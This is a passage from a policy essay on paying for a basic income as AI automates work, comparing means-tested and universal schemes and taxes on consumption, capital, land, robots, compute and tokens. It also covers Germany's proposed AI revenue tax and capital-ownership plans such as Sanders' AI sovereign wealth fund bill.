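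A better argument for targeting is that withdrawing benefits faster as income rises concentrates help on people with the least. Browne and Immervoll conclude that a basic income is not a cost-effective way to reduce poverty directly. But faster withdrawal also reduces the reward for earning a little more. A government can make the same choice under a universal scheme by taxing low incomes heavily, as the 50% tax above does.

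The two methods differ more in practice. People have to claim a means-tested benefit, and many don't, because they don't know about it, find the process difficult or feel ashamed. Hernández (2025) notes that many eligible people in the European Union do not receive minimum-income benefits. If one of the five people on $20,000 failed to claim, the targeted scheme would save $7,200, but someone it was meant to help would get nothing. A universal payment also carries less stigma, since receiving it does not mark anyone as poor.

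A universal payment also avoids the delay of checking someone's income when they lose a job. Browne and Immervoll object that spending on a basic income, unlike spending on unemployment benefit, does not rise in a recession. This is true of the gross payments, but someone who loses a $50,000 job goes from breaking even to gaining $12,000, because they stop paying the tax that funds the basic income.

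A universal scheme's main practical disadvantage is that its taxes are easier to see. The person on $50,000 sees $12,000 more tax on their payslips and has to trust that the government will keep returning it. A means-tested scheme can reduce a low earner's gain from working just as much, but by reducing their benefit as they earn more, which few people think of as a tax.

Savings on administration would not pay for the difference. Browne and Immervoll report that administration accounts for 1% to 6% of total spending on social protection in Europe. In the United States, it accounts for 1% to 2% of the cost of benefits without a means test, and four to five times that share for means-tested ones.

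Widespread job losses would weaken the case for targeting. If five of the ten people lost all their income, paying only them would cost $60,000, half as much as paying everyone. If nine did, it would cost $108,000, and the means test would exclude only one person. But little income would then be left to tax unless the ten included the owners of the machines.

### Effects on later generations

These calculations mostly hold people's behaviour fixed. In *Universal Basic Income*, published in the American Economic Review, Daruich and Fernández (2024) built a model of the US economy in which people respond over several generations. They decide whether to attend college, how much to work and save, and how much to spend on their children's skills. They can lose their jobs or see their pay fall, and they can borrow only a limited amount. In the model, every adult receives $1,000 a month in 2020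 dollars, funded by a higher tax on labour income.

In this model, adults alive when the payment begins lose welfare equivalent to 5.9% of their consumption on average, and 26.6% favour the policy, according to the Daruich and Fernández appendix. People born after the economy has fully adjusted lose 21.9%. By then output is 19.5% lower than without the policy and people work 21.3% fewer hours, although after-tax income inequality has halved.

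The losses vary with skill, education and age. In the 2022 version of the paper, whose figures differ slightly, Daruich and Fernández report that adults in the lowest quarter for cognitive skills gain 1.7% on average, while those in the highest quarter lose 13.2%. College graduates lose 11.9% and other adults 3.1%. Younger adults generally lose more than older ones, presumably because they have more years of higher taxes ahead. Losses vary less by wealth, averaging between 5.6% and 6.6% across wealth groups.

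The losses grow because each effect adds to the next. A higher tax reduces the reward for working, studying and developing children's skills. The guaranteed income also gives people less reason to keep what Daruich calls "rainy-day savings" in an interview with Stanford Social Innovation Review. When people save less, companies have less capital, so wages fall. The government also collects less tax on capital income and has to raise the tax on labour again. Parents spend about 11% less on their children's skills, which makes the next generation less productive.

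One experiment in Daruich and Fernández's model helps to explain why donor-funded trials can look so much better than a national scheme. When a single generation received the payment and nobody had to pay for it, that generation gained the equivalent of 27.3% of its consumption. When the same generation had to pay the tax, it lost the equivalent of 4%.

The results depend heavily on how the economy responds and which tax funds the payment. If the capital stock stays fixed, current adults gain 2.4% and later generations lose only 4.2%. If a consumption tax (a tax on spending) funds the payment instead, current adults gain 1.6% and later generations gain 7.2%, but the tax rate would have to rise from 5% to about 43%. Daruich and Fernández attribute these gains to relying less on labour taxes, not to the basic income itself. They also note that two similar models, by Conesa and colleagues and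 by Luduvice, find long-run gains from similarly sized payments. Both use consumption taxes and leave out parents' investment in children.

Greater risk at work makes the payment more valuable as insurance, but the policy still causes a loss overall. Doubling the variance of wage shocks reduces the loss to 3.5% for current adults and 18.3% for later generations. In a separate test, more frequent job loss makes the policy less harmful for current adults but worse for later generations. Adults who have already chosen their education and built savings can do less to prepare for the new risk, so they benefit more from the insurance.

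These tests are a poor guide to an economy in which AI does most of the work. In the model, people who lose jobs through bad luck can find work again, education still raises wages, and owners of capital receive a third of income with or without the policy. If machines could replace the lost labour, shorter hours and less schooling would reduce output much less. The paper also leaves out any improvement in mental health. It gives a strong reason not to fund a large basic income from wages while the economy still depends on human skill, but it can't show whether a payment funded mainly by capital would work once the economy no longer does.

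### Keeping up with growth

A basic income of $12,000 is 24% of an average income of $50,000, but only 12% if the average rises to $100,000. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggest linking it to output or capital so that it rises automatically.

The choice of measure matters more if AI changes how income is divided. Suppose average income doubles to $100,000, prices rise by 20%, and the labour share falls from 60% to 40%. Wages per person then rise from $30,000 to $40,000, and capital income per person rises from $20,000 to $60,000.

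| The payment rises with | New payment | Value at the original prices | Share of average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12,000 | $10,000 | 12% |
| Prices | $14,400 | $12,000 | 14.4% |
| Wages per person | $16,000 | $13,333 | 16% |
| Average income | $24,000 | $20,000 | 24% |
| Capital income | $36,000 | $30,000 | 36% |

Linking the payment to prices preserves what it can buy, which may be enough for a safety net. But recipients would fall behind everyone else and could struggle to pay for things that remain scarce, such as housing in large cities. Linking the payment to wages would work especially badly if AI held wages down, because the payment would grow slowly when people needed it most.

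Linking a basic income to average income would give everyone a constant share of growth and keep the required tax on all income at 24%. Linking it to capital income would let recipients gain as income shifted from workers to owners. If a tax on capital income alone funded that payment, the rate would be 60% both before and after the shift.

These links can also lower the payment. If average income fell by 10% from $50,000, a payment fixed at 24% of it would drop from $12,000 to $10,800 during a recession. Using an average over several years would soften the cut, though the government might then have to borrow. Owners of capital would also have a reason to lobby for slower increases, as Growiec and colleagues point out. A legislature could give in to them by changing the index or suspending it for a few years, without voting to cut the payment.

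## Which taxes could replace taxes on wages?

Taxes on spending and on unusually high profits are the best replacements for wage taxes as long as people still buy most of what the economy produces. Taxes on robots or AI use have narrower bases and are easier to avoid. However, they could slow automation, which a profit tax may not do.

*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the future into two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers but people remain the main consumers, so a consumption tax can cover most output. In the second, AI systems produce most output and use a growing share of it themselves, for example to build data centres and power plants, and neither wage taxes nor consumption taxes cover that share.

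### The limits of taxing wages

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. Raising the rate can make up for a falling labour share only to a point, because people work less as the rate rises. In their model, the most that a wage tax can raise is

maximum revenue ÷ national income = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share).

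Here ε (epsilon) measures how strongly working time responds to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%. At that value, a wage tax could raise at most 46% of national income at a labour share of 60%, 33% at a share of 40%, and 9.5% at a share of 10%. All American taxes together raise about 25%, which a wage tax could not match at any rate once the labour share fell below about 29%. Reaching these maximums would also require tax rates ranging from 77% at a labour share of 60% to 95% at a share of 10%. If AI made the economy much larger, a wage tax might still raise more money than it does now, but it would pay for a shrinking share of government spending.

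### Why tax spending rather than saving

The normal return on an investment is just enough to persuade someone to make it, and economists call anything above that rent. Taxing rent does not discourage the investment, but taxing the normal return does.

Without tax, $1 saved for 30 years at 5% a year grows to $4.32. If the government takes 40% of each year's return, the money grows at 3% and reaches $2.43. The saver loses 57% of the gain, more than the 40% tax rate, because each year's tax also removes the returns that money would have earned later.

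Now suppose the government instead takes 40 cents of every dollar people spend. The saver can buy 60 cents' worth of goods today or $2.59 worth in 30 years. Waiting multiplies what they can buy by 4.32, as it would without the tax. The tax makes the saver poorer but gives them no reason to spend sooner. This holds only if the rate stays constant, since people who expect an increase will buy what they can beforehand.

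A consumption tax at a constant rate has the same effect as a wage tax plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, because people pay it on whatever they spend, wherever the money came from. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, adding 25% to prices is equivalent to taking 20% of wages and 20% of initial wealth. The tax therefore still raises revenue when wages disappear. But introducing it taxes retired people a second time when they spend savings from wages that were already taxed.

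A consumption tax would need a high rate. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all American taxes with one would require a rate of about 37.5%, since consumption is about two-thirds of income. By the same arithmetic, a basic income worth 24% of national income would add another 36 percentage points. In Daruich and Fernández's model, a basic income required a similar increase.

At a combined rate above 70%, many sellers would ask for cash and not report the sale. People would also do more for themselves, because that work is untaxed. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, a tax on goods encourages someone to wash dishes by hand instead of using a dishwasher. The losses from these changes in behavior grow roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate would roughly quadruple them. Governments could reduce the losses by taxing goods that are easy to sell illegally at lower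 rates than goods that are easy to monitor.

If the consumption tax can't rise any further, Korinek and Lockwood also accept some tax on the normal return on capital. A small initial tax on returns barely changes how much people save, but it immediately redistributes money from those who own the most.

### Is a consumption tax unfair to the poor?

A consumption tax is regressive on its own, because poorer households spend a larger share of their income and so pay a larger share of it in tax. If one person earns $20,000 and spends it all, and another earns $200,000 and spends half, a tax of 20 cents on each dollar spent costs the first person $4,000, or 20% of income, and the second $20,000, or 10%.

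But if the government divides the $24,000 equally, each person receives $12,000, so the poorer one gains a net $8,000 and the richer one loses $8,000. The objection is therefore much weaker when a consumption tax funds a basic income than when it funds general spending. A government could also tax each person's income minus their net saving, at rates that rise with that amount, but it would need reliable records of what people save.

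A consumption tax is less effective at taxing wealth that nobody spends. The richer person above pays nothing on the $100,000 they save, perhaps for decades, and may eventually spend it in another country. Meanwhile, the money can buy companies or political influence. If a small group came to own most of the machines, a consumption tax could finance everyone else's living standard without reducing that group's power.

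### Taxing AI capital directly

Unspent wealth also makes the second stage difficult. Suppose a company reinvests nearly all its earnings in more data centres, and its owners already have everything they want to buy. A consumption tax would collect little from them. Korinek and Lockwood compare the company's capital to a growing tree. The more people harvest now, the less they can harvest later.

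In the simplest model, the best yearly tax on the whole stock of AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, assumed to be about 4%. For example, if a stock of 100 grows to 120 in a year before tax, a 4% tax collects 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to reinvest. A 20% tax collects 24 but leaves only 96, so the stock shrinks. By the tenth year, the 4% tax collects more that year than the 20% tax, 17.2 against 16.6, and the gap keeps growing.

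A 4% tax on the stock is substantial, since it takes nearly a quarter of the first year's growth. The best rate also depends on how people value present and future income. If they care less about extra income later because they will be much richer by then, the same paper puts the best rate at about 11%.

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, commented on an earlier draft of Korinek and Lockwood's paper. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025), he agrees that consumption taxes will probably have to rise but thinks the change is manageable. He notes that most rich countries already have a value added tax, and that American tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Korinek and Lockwood accept much of this in the published version. Weinzierl is more worried about people losing their occupations,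 and would rather use the money to reward many kinds of work than pay a large UBI. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social contact or political stability.

Weinzierl also thinks the case against taxing capital is weaker than standard theory suggests. In an economy of abundance, losing some investment would matter little, and taxing the owners of AI could persuade everyone else that the system was legitimate. Weinzierl asks why AI systems outside human control would let anyone tax them. The harvesting formula doesn't help here, because it assumes that the state can collect the tax. It is more useful if AI companies still have human owners who obey the law but spend little.

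### Profits, wealth and land

Some profit taxes spare the normal return. Suppose a government taxes a company's cash flow at 50% and lets it deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. A $100 project then costs the company $50, because the deduction saves it $50 in tax. If the project returns $105 a year later, the company keeps $52.50, a gain of 5%. If it returns $150, the company keeps $75, a gain of 50%. Both percentages are the same as without the tax, so any project that was worth doing before the tax still is. The government has in effect bought half of each project, so it shares in any rent.

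A government that takes half the profits from successful projects must also pay half the cost of those that fail. Governments find this difficult, and they can't easily tell rent from a reward for risk. An AI company's 50% return may look like rent, but investors may have backed the company only because they hoped for such a return after losing money on several others. Existing company taxes can instead subsidize debt-financed investment when firms can deduct interest and write off equipment faster than it wears out, as Korinek and Lockwood point out.

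A yearly wealth tax is a poor way to target economic rent. A 2% tax takes 40% of the return from someone who earns 5% on their assets, but only 10% from someone who earns 20%. However, it does reach wealth that produces no taxable income in a given year, such as shares the owner never sells.

Land is the classic source of rent because nobody can make more of it or move it abroad. Suppose a plot brings in $10,000 a year and sells for $200,000. If the government takes half the rent, buyers will pay only about $100,000. The person who owns the plot when the tax is announced bears the whole loss, because later buyers pay less for the land. The tax doesn't discourage construction if it leaves out the value of buildings, though that value is hard to separate from the land's.

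Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, so even taxing all of those earnings would not pay for a basic income worth 24%. Land could become a larger source of revenue if AI made other things cheap while sites for homes and data centres remained scarce. Korinek and Lockwood add other assets in limited supply, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can replicate.

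### Robots, computing power and tokens

The table compares the main taxes on capital and AI. Tokens are the units of text or data that AI models process.

| Measure | What the government charges for | Who probably bears it | How people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income tax | Profits, dividends, interest and capital gains | Owners, and workers if investment falls | Shifting profits abroad; never selling assets |
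| Land tax | The value of land without buildings | Whoever owns the land when the tax begins | Getting a low valuation |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating automated machines | Firms that automate and their customers | Redesigning machines to fall outside the legal definition; importing the goods |
| Compute tax | AI chips or data centres | Data-centre owners and AI users | Building in another country |
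| Token tax | Use of AI models | Mostly AI users | Running a model privately; buying from abroad |
| Tradable permits | The right to build robots or computing capacity | Owners, and customers if the limit raises prices | Building secretly or in a country without the limit |

Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing robots or computing power in the first stage because both are productive capital. They compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, which would benefit from such an exemption, but the argument follows from the standard case against taxing productive equipment.

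The case for a robot tax is stronger if the tax is temporary. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied robot taxes in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). According to the summary in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), they found that the best robot tax falls to zero as displaced workers retire and younger people choose occupations knowing what machines can do. Slowing automation protects the wages of a 55-year-old machine operator who can't easily retrain as a nurse, whereas a 20-year-old can choose nursing from the start. This reason for ending the tax wouldn't hold if AI could do every occupation, because younger workers would have nothing safer to choose.

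Token taxes have attracted interest because AI companies already count tokens to bill customers. Growiec and colleagues list *Token Taxes* (2026), by Irwin, Wu and Barez, among the proposals, and a US bill would spend the revenue from such a tax on jobs. However, a token is a poor measure of value. If the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $1, a fixed tax of $1 per million tokens rises from 10% of the price to 100%. A percentage tax avoids this but brings in less as prices fall. Companies could also change how their models divide text, so that the same answer uses fewer tokens.

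Korinek and Lockwood would charge a token tax only to consumers. Suppose a software firm supplies an accountant, who works for a restaurant, and all three use AI. If each pays the tax, the accountant's fee includes some of the software firm's tax, and the price of a meal includes some of both. A large company that runs its own models and does its own accounting may avoid much of this accumulated tax. Exempting businesses solves the problem, but the tax then misses the AI that replaces workers. A law firm that automates contracts would pay nothing on its tokens, while someone asking a chatbot for a recipe would pay. Value added tax already applies to both what the client pays for a contract and the chatbot subscription, so a token tax on consumers would do little more than raise the tax rate on one service.

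Governments could require owners to buy tradable permits before they build robots or add computing power. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries limit total production of both, auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. If a robot costs $50,000 and will earn its owner $80,000 in today's money, a company would bid up to $30,000 for a permit. If better AI raises the robot's earnings to $130,000, the company would bid up to $80,000, so the public's share grows without a new law.

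Owners can't avoid this charge by hiding profits later, but inspectors would have to find every factory and data centre. The limit also means people go without whatever the robots it prevents would have produced. If permits never expire, revenue depends on new construction, so funding a yearly dividend would require permits that owners have to renew.

### Which taxes would reduce inequality most?

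Growiec and colleagues compare these measures, assuming that the government pays out the revenue as a basic income. They find that taxes on capital or computing power, permits, and universal basic capital (which gives every citizen income-producing assets) reduce income inequality the most in the long run. Taxes on consumption, land and energy have weaker or less certain effects. A token tax ranks last, with no lasting effect, although in the short run it could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax because so few people own AI companies.

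The ranking depends on what remains scarce. In the model, AI software and physical capital such as chips and robots need each other. If the two start with equal weight and people no longer matter for production, the equations imply that

software's income ÷ hardware's income = (amount of AI work ÷ amount of hardware)^θ.

The exponent θ (theta) is negative because software and hardware are not much use without each other. Suppose θ is −1 and the amount of work done by AI software grows a hundredfold relative to hardware. Software income would then be a hundredth of hardware income. A 40% tax on software income would raise about 0.4% of national income, while the same tax on hardware income would raise nearly 40%. If θ were 0.5 instead, better software could make up for missing hardware. Software income would then be ten times hardware income, and the tax on it would raise far more.

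Revenue from a token tax also dwindles in the model if people remain the bottleneck, because the income then goes to workers and hardware. The tax therefore ranks low as long as software becomes plentiful while something else stays scarce. Capital taxes rank high under full automation only if that scarce thing is hardware. If robots could quickly build more robots and chips, the bottleneck might become land, energy or minerals, which the model leaves out.

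Two features of real AI markets weaken this result as an argument against token taxes. Customers who buy tokens also pay for the chips that process them, so a tax on the full price would fall on some hardware income even if the software were free. A company whose AI is much better than its rivals' could also keep charging for it, whereas software in the economic model earns roughly what it contributes to output. The result is a good reason not to rely on token taxes permanently, but it doesn't show that they would raise almost nothing.

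Growiec and colleagues also state that a basic income alone does not change inequality, so its effect depends entirely on the tax. This is true only of absolute gaps. Suppose that two people have incomes of 10 and 90, and each receives 50 from outside. Their incomes rise to 60 and 140, so the gap is still 80, but the richer person now has 2.3 times as much as the poorer one instead of nine times. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which is more than "slightly", the word used in a footnote to the paper. The paper's equations measure each income relative to the average, and on that measure the variance falls by three quarters.

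Suppose a 50% tax on two people's incomes, 10 and 90, pays for an equal transfer to both. The tax leaves them with 5 and 45, so the ratio between their incomes is still nine. The transfer raises their incomes to 30 and 70, which cuts the ratio to 2.3. The flat tax halves the absolute gap from 80 to 40, and the transfer leaves that gap unchanged. The choice of tax still matters greatly, because a tax that falls mainly on owners of capital takes more from the person with 90.

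### Can a tax slow automation?

The taxes discussed so far are meant to raise money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead examine whether taxes or a basic income would change how many workers companies replace. They argue that competing companies automate too much, because each keeps all the savings from replacing its workers while its rivals suffer most of the resulting loss of customers.

Suppose that ten identical firms pay 100 for each task a person does, and that AI can do it for 30, which saves 70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, so each automated task reduces the firms' combined sales by half of 70, or 35. The firms share sales equally, so the one that automates loses only 3.5. Tasks also become harder to automate, which adds a cost of 100 × *a* when a firm has already automated a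 share *a* of its tasks. The profit from automating one more task is therefore

70 − 3.5 − 100*a*.

This reaches zero when the firm has automated 66.5% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 35 and stop automating at 35% of tasks. Their profit per task would then be about 6.1 higher than with no automation, compared with 1.2 higher when each firm acts alone. But no firm would hold back voluntarily, because it would lose the savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs.

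A 40% profit tax changes the expression to

0.6 × (70 − 3.5 − 100*a*),

which is still zero at 66.5%. The tax takes the same share of the gains and the costs, so the most profitable choice stays the same. A basic income increases customers' spending by a fixed amount, however many tasks the firm automates. It raises total profit but not the profit from automating the next task. A charge of 31.5 per automated task does affect that decision, since

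70 − 31.5 − 3.5 − 100*a*

reaches zero at 35%, the level the firms would choose together. In general, the charge that achieves this is the total loss of sales per task multiplied by (1 − 1/*N*), where *N* is the number of firms.

The result for the profit tax holds only if firms can deduct every cost of automating, including the cost of reorganising work. If they can't, the tax discourages automation too. The result for the basic income holds only if the extra spending stays the same when people lose their jobs. If a wage tax funded the payment, layoffs would reduce the revenue. The government could then cut the payment, which would reduce spending further. Or it could maintain the payment by borrowing or taxing owners, which would replace some of the lost sales and slightly increase the incentive to automate.

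The claim that firms automate too much requires stronger assumptions. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. If they spent half of their profits this way, automation in the example would fall only from 66.5% to about 64%, but owners can also spend on other goods or on new investment that employs people. The model also fixes output, so lower spending lowers prices, and its measure of welfare includes sellers' losses from lower prices but not buyers' gains. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to appear as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and accept that displacement has not reached that scale.

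The model is therefore a weak basis for introducing an automation tax in 2026, but it shows that paying people a basic income need not slow the loss of jobs. The tax would not raise much revenue either. In the example, it would raise about 11 for every 100 of original wages, less than half of the income that displaced workers would still be missing. To collect it, officials would have to decide which tasks a firm had automated, and firms could respond by moving the work abroad.

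### Germany's proposed tax on AI revenue

In an interview published by the newspaper Tagesspiegel on 13 October 2026, Wildberger, the digital minister, called for taxing the "extremely high" revenue from AI. Wildberger wanted the money to pay for retraining, and expected total employment to grow eventually but shift towards skilled trades and care, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Niemcy* (2026).

Wildberger retreated the same day, saying, "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*). He did not rule out a later tax, but he named no rate, tax base or timetable. By November he was describing an AI tax as a long-term option to consider once businesses were using the technology (*Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe*, 2026).

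Experts consulted for Kipper's *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (2026) warn that an AI tax would not address the cause of the welfare state's problems, would threaten mid-sized companies and would make Germany less competitive. Cornelißen objects that it would tax the tool instead of the problem. Birgit Janik argues in the press release *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern* (2026) that it would make progress and productivity more expensive.

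The critics are right that a tax on AI revenue could not support the welfare state by itself, as the earlier example of the German insurance analyst shows. If AI costing €10,000 a year replaces the analyst, the employer saves €48,200 and the state loses €26,900 in income tax and social contributions. A 10% tax on AI revenue would raise €1,000, and replacing all the lost revenue would require a rate of 269%. Existing taxes on the employer's extra profit would raise more, about €14,400, because most of the gain goes to the company that uses the AI rather than the one that sells it.

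The warning about competitiveness looks exaggerated in this case, since €1,000 is about 2% of what the employer saves. The tax would do more harm where AI brings only a small benefit. A workshop that pays €10,000 for software that helps its staff, and gains €10,500 from it, would give it up if the price rose by €1,000. A tax on revenue applies equally to AI that replaces people and AI that helps them.

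How much a revenue tax would endanger mid-sized firms depends on its design. At a rate of 10%, an AI company with revenue of €100 million and costs of €95 million would owe €10 million, twice its profit, and would lose money unless it could raise its prices. A German firm that builds products on another company's model could bear the tax twice, once in the price of the model and again on its own sales. Letting businesses reclaim the tax paid on their purchases would prevent this, but Germany's value added tax already works that way. It also applies to foreign companies that sell to German consumers but earn their profits elsewhere.

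## Should governments give people cash, services, jobs or capital?

Cash suits everyday living costs because people usually know best what they need to buy. It works less well for illness and disability, where needs vary enormously, and it can't replace the company and status that many people get from a job. Capital would give citizens a share of future growth but also expose them to losses. A government could combine cash, services, jobs and capital, but money spent on one can't be spent on the others.

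### Five uses for the same money

Suppose a tax on AI profits raises $200,000 a year for a community of 100 people. A basic income would pay each person $2,000 a year.

Universal basic services are free public services meant to cover basic needs, so the money would go to whoever needs it. A $2,000 cheque is little help to someone who needs hospital treatment costing $200,000, but a shared health service could pay the whole bill. Services work less well for food and clothing, because tastes differ. In 2017 the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London estimated that free housing and food for those most in need, plus free local buses and basic internet access for everyone, would cost Britain about £42 billion a year. That is far less than the gross cost of even a modest basic income, mainly because the housing and food would go to a small part of the population.

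A job guarantee offers a publicly funded job to anyone who wants one. If each job costs $50,000, including supervision and materials, the $200,000 would fund four jobs. Everyone else would benefit only from the work those four people did, such as childcare.

The government could also use the money to build a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for dividends or public services. If its shares earned 5% a year after inflation and it reinvested everything, after about 14 years the fund could pay each resident $2,000 a year without further tax. Universal basic capital would put the same shares into 100 personal accounts. Neither option would give much help to someone who lost their job in the second year.

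| Design | What a resident receives | If AI profits double | If AI profits collapse | Who controls the assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | $2,000 in cash | The payment rises only if the law links it to revenue | The state cuts the payment, borrows or raises other taxes | Private owners, whom the state can tax and regulate |
| Basic services | Services according to need | Better services, if the legislature spends the extra money | Cuts, borrowing or other taxes | Private owners; the state runs or buys the services |
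| Job guarantee | A wage, for those who take a job | Money for more jobs | Less money, perhaps just as more people need jobs | Private owners; public bodies choose the work |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A dividend or services, after some years | The fund and its payments grow | The fund and its payments shrink | The state or its appointed managers |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and their dividends | Each person's wealth grows | Each person's wealth shrinks | Each citizen, within any limits on selling |

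How much a fund gains or loses from AI depends on what it owns. A fund with a fifth of its value in AI companies would gain 20% if their shares doubled and lose 20% if the companies failed completely. In the same cases, a fund that held only AI shares would double in value or lose everything. A broad fund also shares in the profits of companies that use AI, which may gain more than the companies that sell it, as in the earlier example of the German insurance analyst.

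AI profits could also collapse without any jobs coming back. If competition drove the price of AI close to the cost of providing it, AI companies would earn little, but employers would have even more reason to replace people. Citizens who relied on a fund of AI shares could then lose their wages and their dividends at the same time.

### Control over capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, classifies such schemes by how much control they give citizens over the assets that produce the income. It covers only what the state does with tax revenue, not how much it raises.

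Ways of supporting people after automation differ in how much control they give citizens. Philanthropy gives the least, because it relies on owners of robots choosing to support everyone else. A basic income gives citizens slightly more control, because they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives those shareholder votes, and the dividends, directly to citizens. Citizens would have the most control if each owned equipment fitted with a device that could redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risks of fitting such devices to critical infrastructure, and include the idea mainly to show how far control could go.

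The order is approximate. A democratically run fund that votes its large holdings as a block might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders who rarely vote. Public services have no fixed place in the order because they can accompany any form of ownership. Trammell and Ho note that Norway's fund pays for public services while Alaska's pays a dividend.

The usual argument for giving people capital is that cash payments last only as long as the state is willing to make them. But even if owning capital is safer, people who receive cash could buy shares, bonds or a family farm with part of it, or spend it all and rely on the next payment. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might provide capital anyway. People used to living on wages may save too little. Concentrated ownership may harm everyone else by giving a few people too much political power. A large fund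 may also invest more cheaply than individuals, and in private companies closed to small investors.

The danger from concentrated ownership is the most persuasive of these reasons, because it would remain even if everyone managed their own money sensibly.

### How shares become concentrated again

Suppose every citizen receives shares worth $40,000 that pay $2,000 a year. If 5% of the remaining holders sell out each year, 36% will still own their shares after 20 years. Many of the sellers would be making a reasonable choice. Someone who owes $10,000 on a credit card at 20% pays $2,000 a year in interest, while $10,000 of shares pays $500. Selling those shares to clear the debt leaves that person $1,500 a year better off. The buyers would mostly be people with money to spare, who tend to own shares already.

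Voting rights would concentrate for a similar reason. One vote among 340 million has almost no effect, so a small shareholder has little reason to charge extra for it. But a buyer who collects enough votes can take control of the company away from the public.

Russia tried something close to giving people capital in 1992, when its government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation had destroyed people's savings, and many quickly sold their vouchers for cash. Within a few years, managers and a small group of investors controlled much of Russian industry. Weak courts and rigged sales of state companies contributed to this, so a richer country with better institutions might do better.

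A ban on selling would slow this process but not stop it. A citizen who spends the whole $2,000 dividend each year still has $40,000 after 30 years. Someone who starts with $4 million, earns the same 5% and spends half the return would have about $8.4 million. The law would also have to stop people from borrowing against their future dividends, as American law does for Social Security payments. People born after the distribution would own nothing unless the state kept issuing shares, perhaps by taking back each holding when its owner died. A ban would also prevent the person with the credit card debt from selling shares to pay it off.

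A sovereign wealth fund avoids sales by individuals, but politicians can still redirect its returns, as Alaska's have done.

### Half of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to receive shares immediately instead of buying them over many years. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would cover companies with gross receipts of more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each company would issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of its equity. A company with 100 shares, for example, would create another 100 for the fund. Existing owners would keep their shares, but their stake in the company would halve. The fund would receive every class of share in proportion, so founders could not protect their control through shares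 with extra votes.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

The fund might not have that much cash. The bill bars any payment that would require it to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If the companies paid dividends of 1.2% of their value, roughly the recent average for large American companies, the fund would receive $84 billion, or about $250 a person. Paying $1,000 a person from dividends would require the companies to distribute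 about $700 billion a year, because half would go to the other owners.

The $7 trillion is also uncertain. It implies that the companies are together worth $14 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, about 6% of that, so most of the rest presumably comes from chipmakers and the AI divisions of large technology companies. Those companies would have to split off their AI businesses within 90 days, and nobody knows what the separate businesses would sell for. If the law reduced the total value by 40%, a 5% payout would fall to about $620 a person.

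If the companies fell in value, the fund would bear half the loss because it would own half of each company, and citizens' payments could shrink. The senator's office says the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would not lose money it had spent on shares, since it would have bought none. The bill also does not guarantee cash payments, because Congress would have to approve spending from the fund and could choose health care, education or housing instead.

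Even a full $1,000 would be far from a living income. A fund that paid out 5% a year would need about $82 trillion to give everyone $12,000 a year.

The bill calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $100 million after the first transfer, half of it privately owned, needs $20 million from new investors for a data centre. If the data centre adds $30 million to the company's value, the private half rises from $50 million to $65 million. The new investors need $20 million of that, which leaves the original owners with $45 million. They would refuse, even though the project is worth $10 million more than it costs. They would gain only if it added more than $40 million. This rule could discourage investment much more than the first transfer, especially at young companies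 that depend on selling shares. Using retained profits would avoid the problem, because the fund would then bear half the cost.

The $200 million threshold creates another bad incentive. A robotics company with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would have to hand over half its equity, even if it was making a loss.

#### Who would run the fund

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

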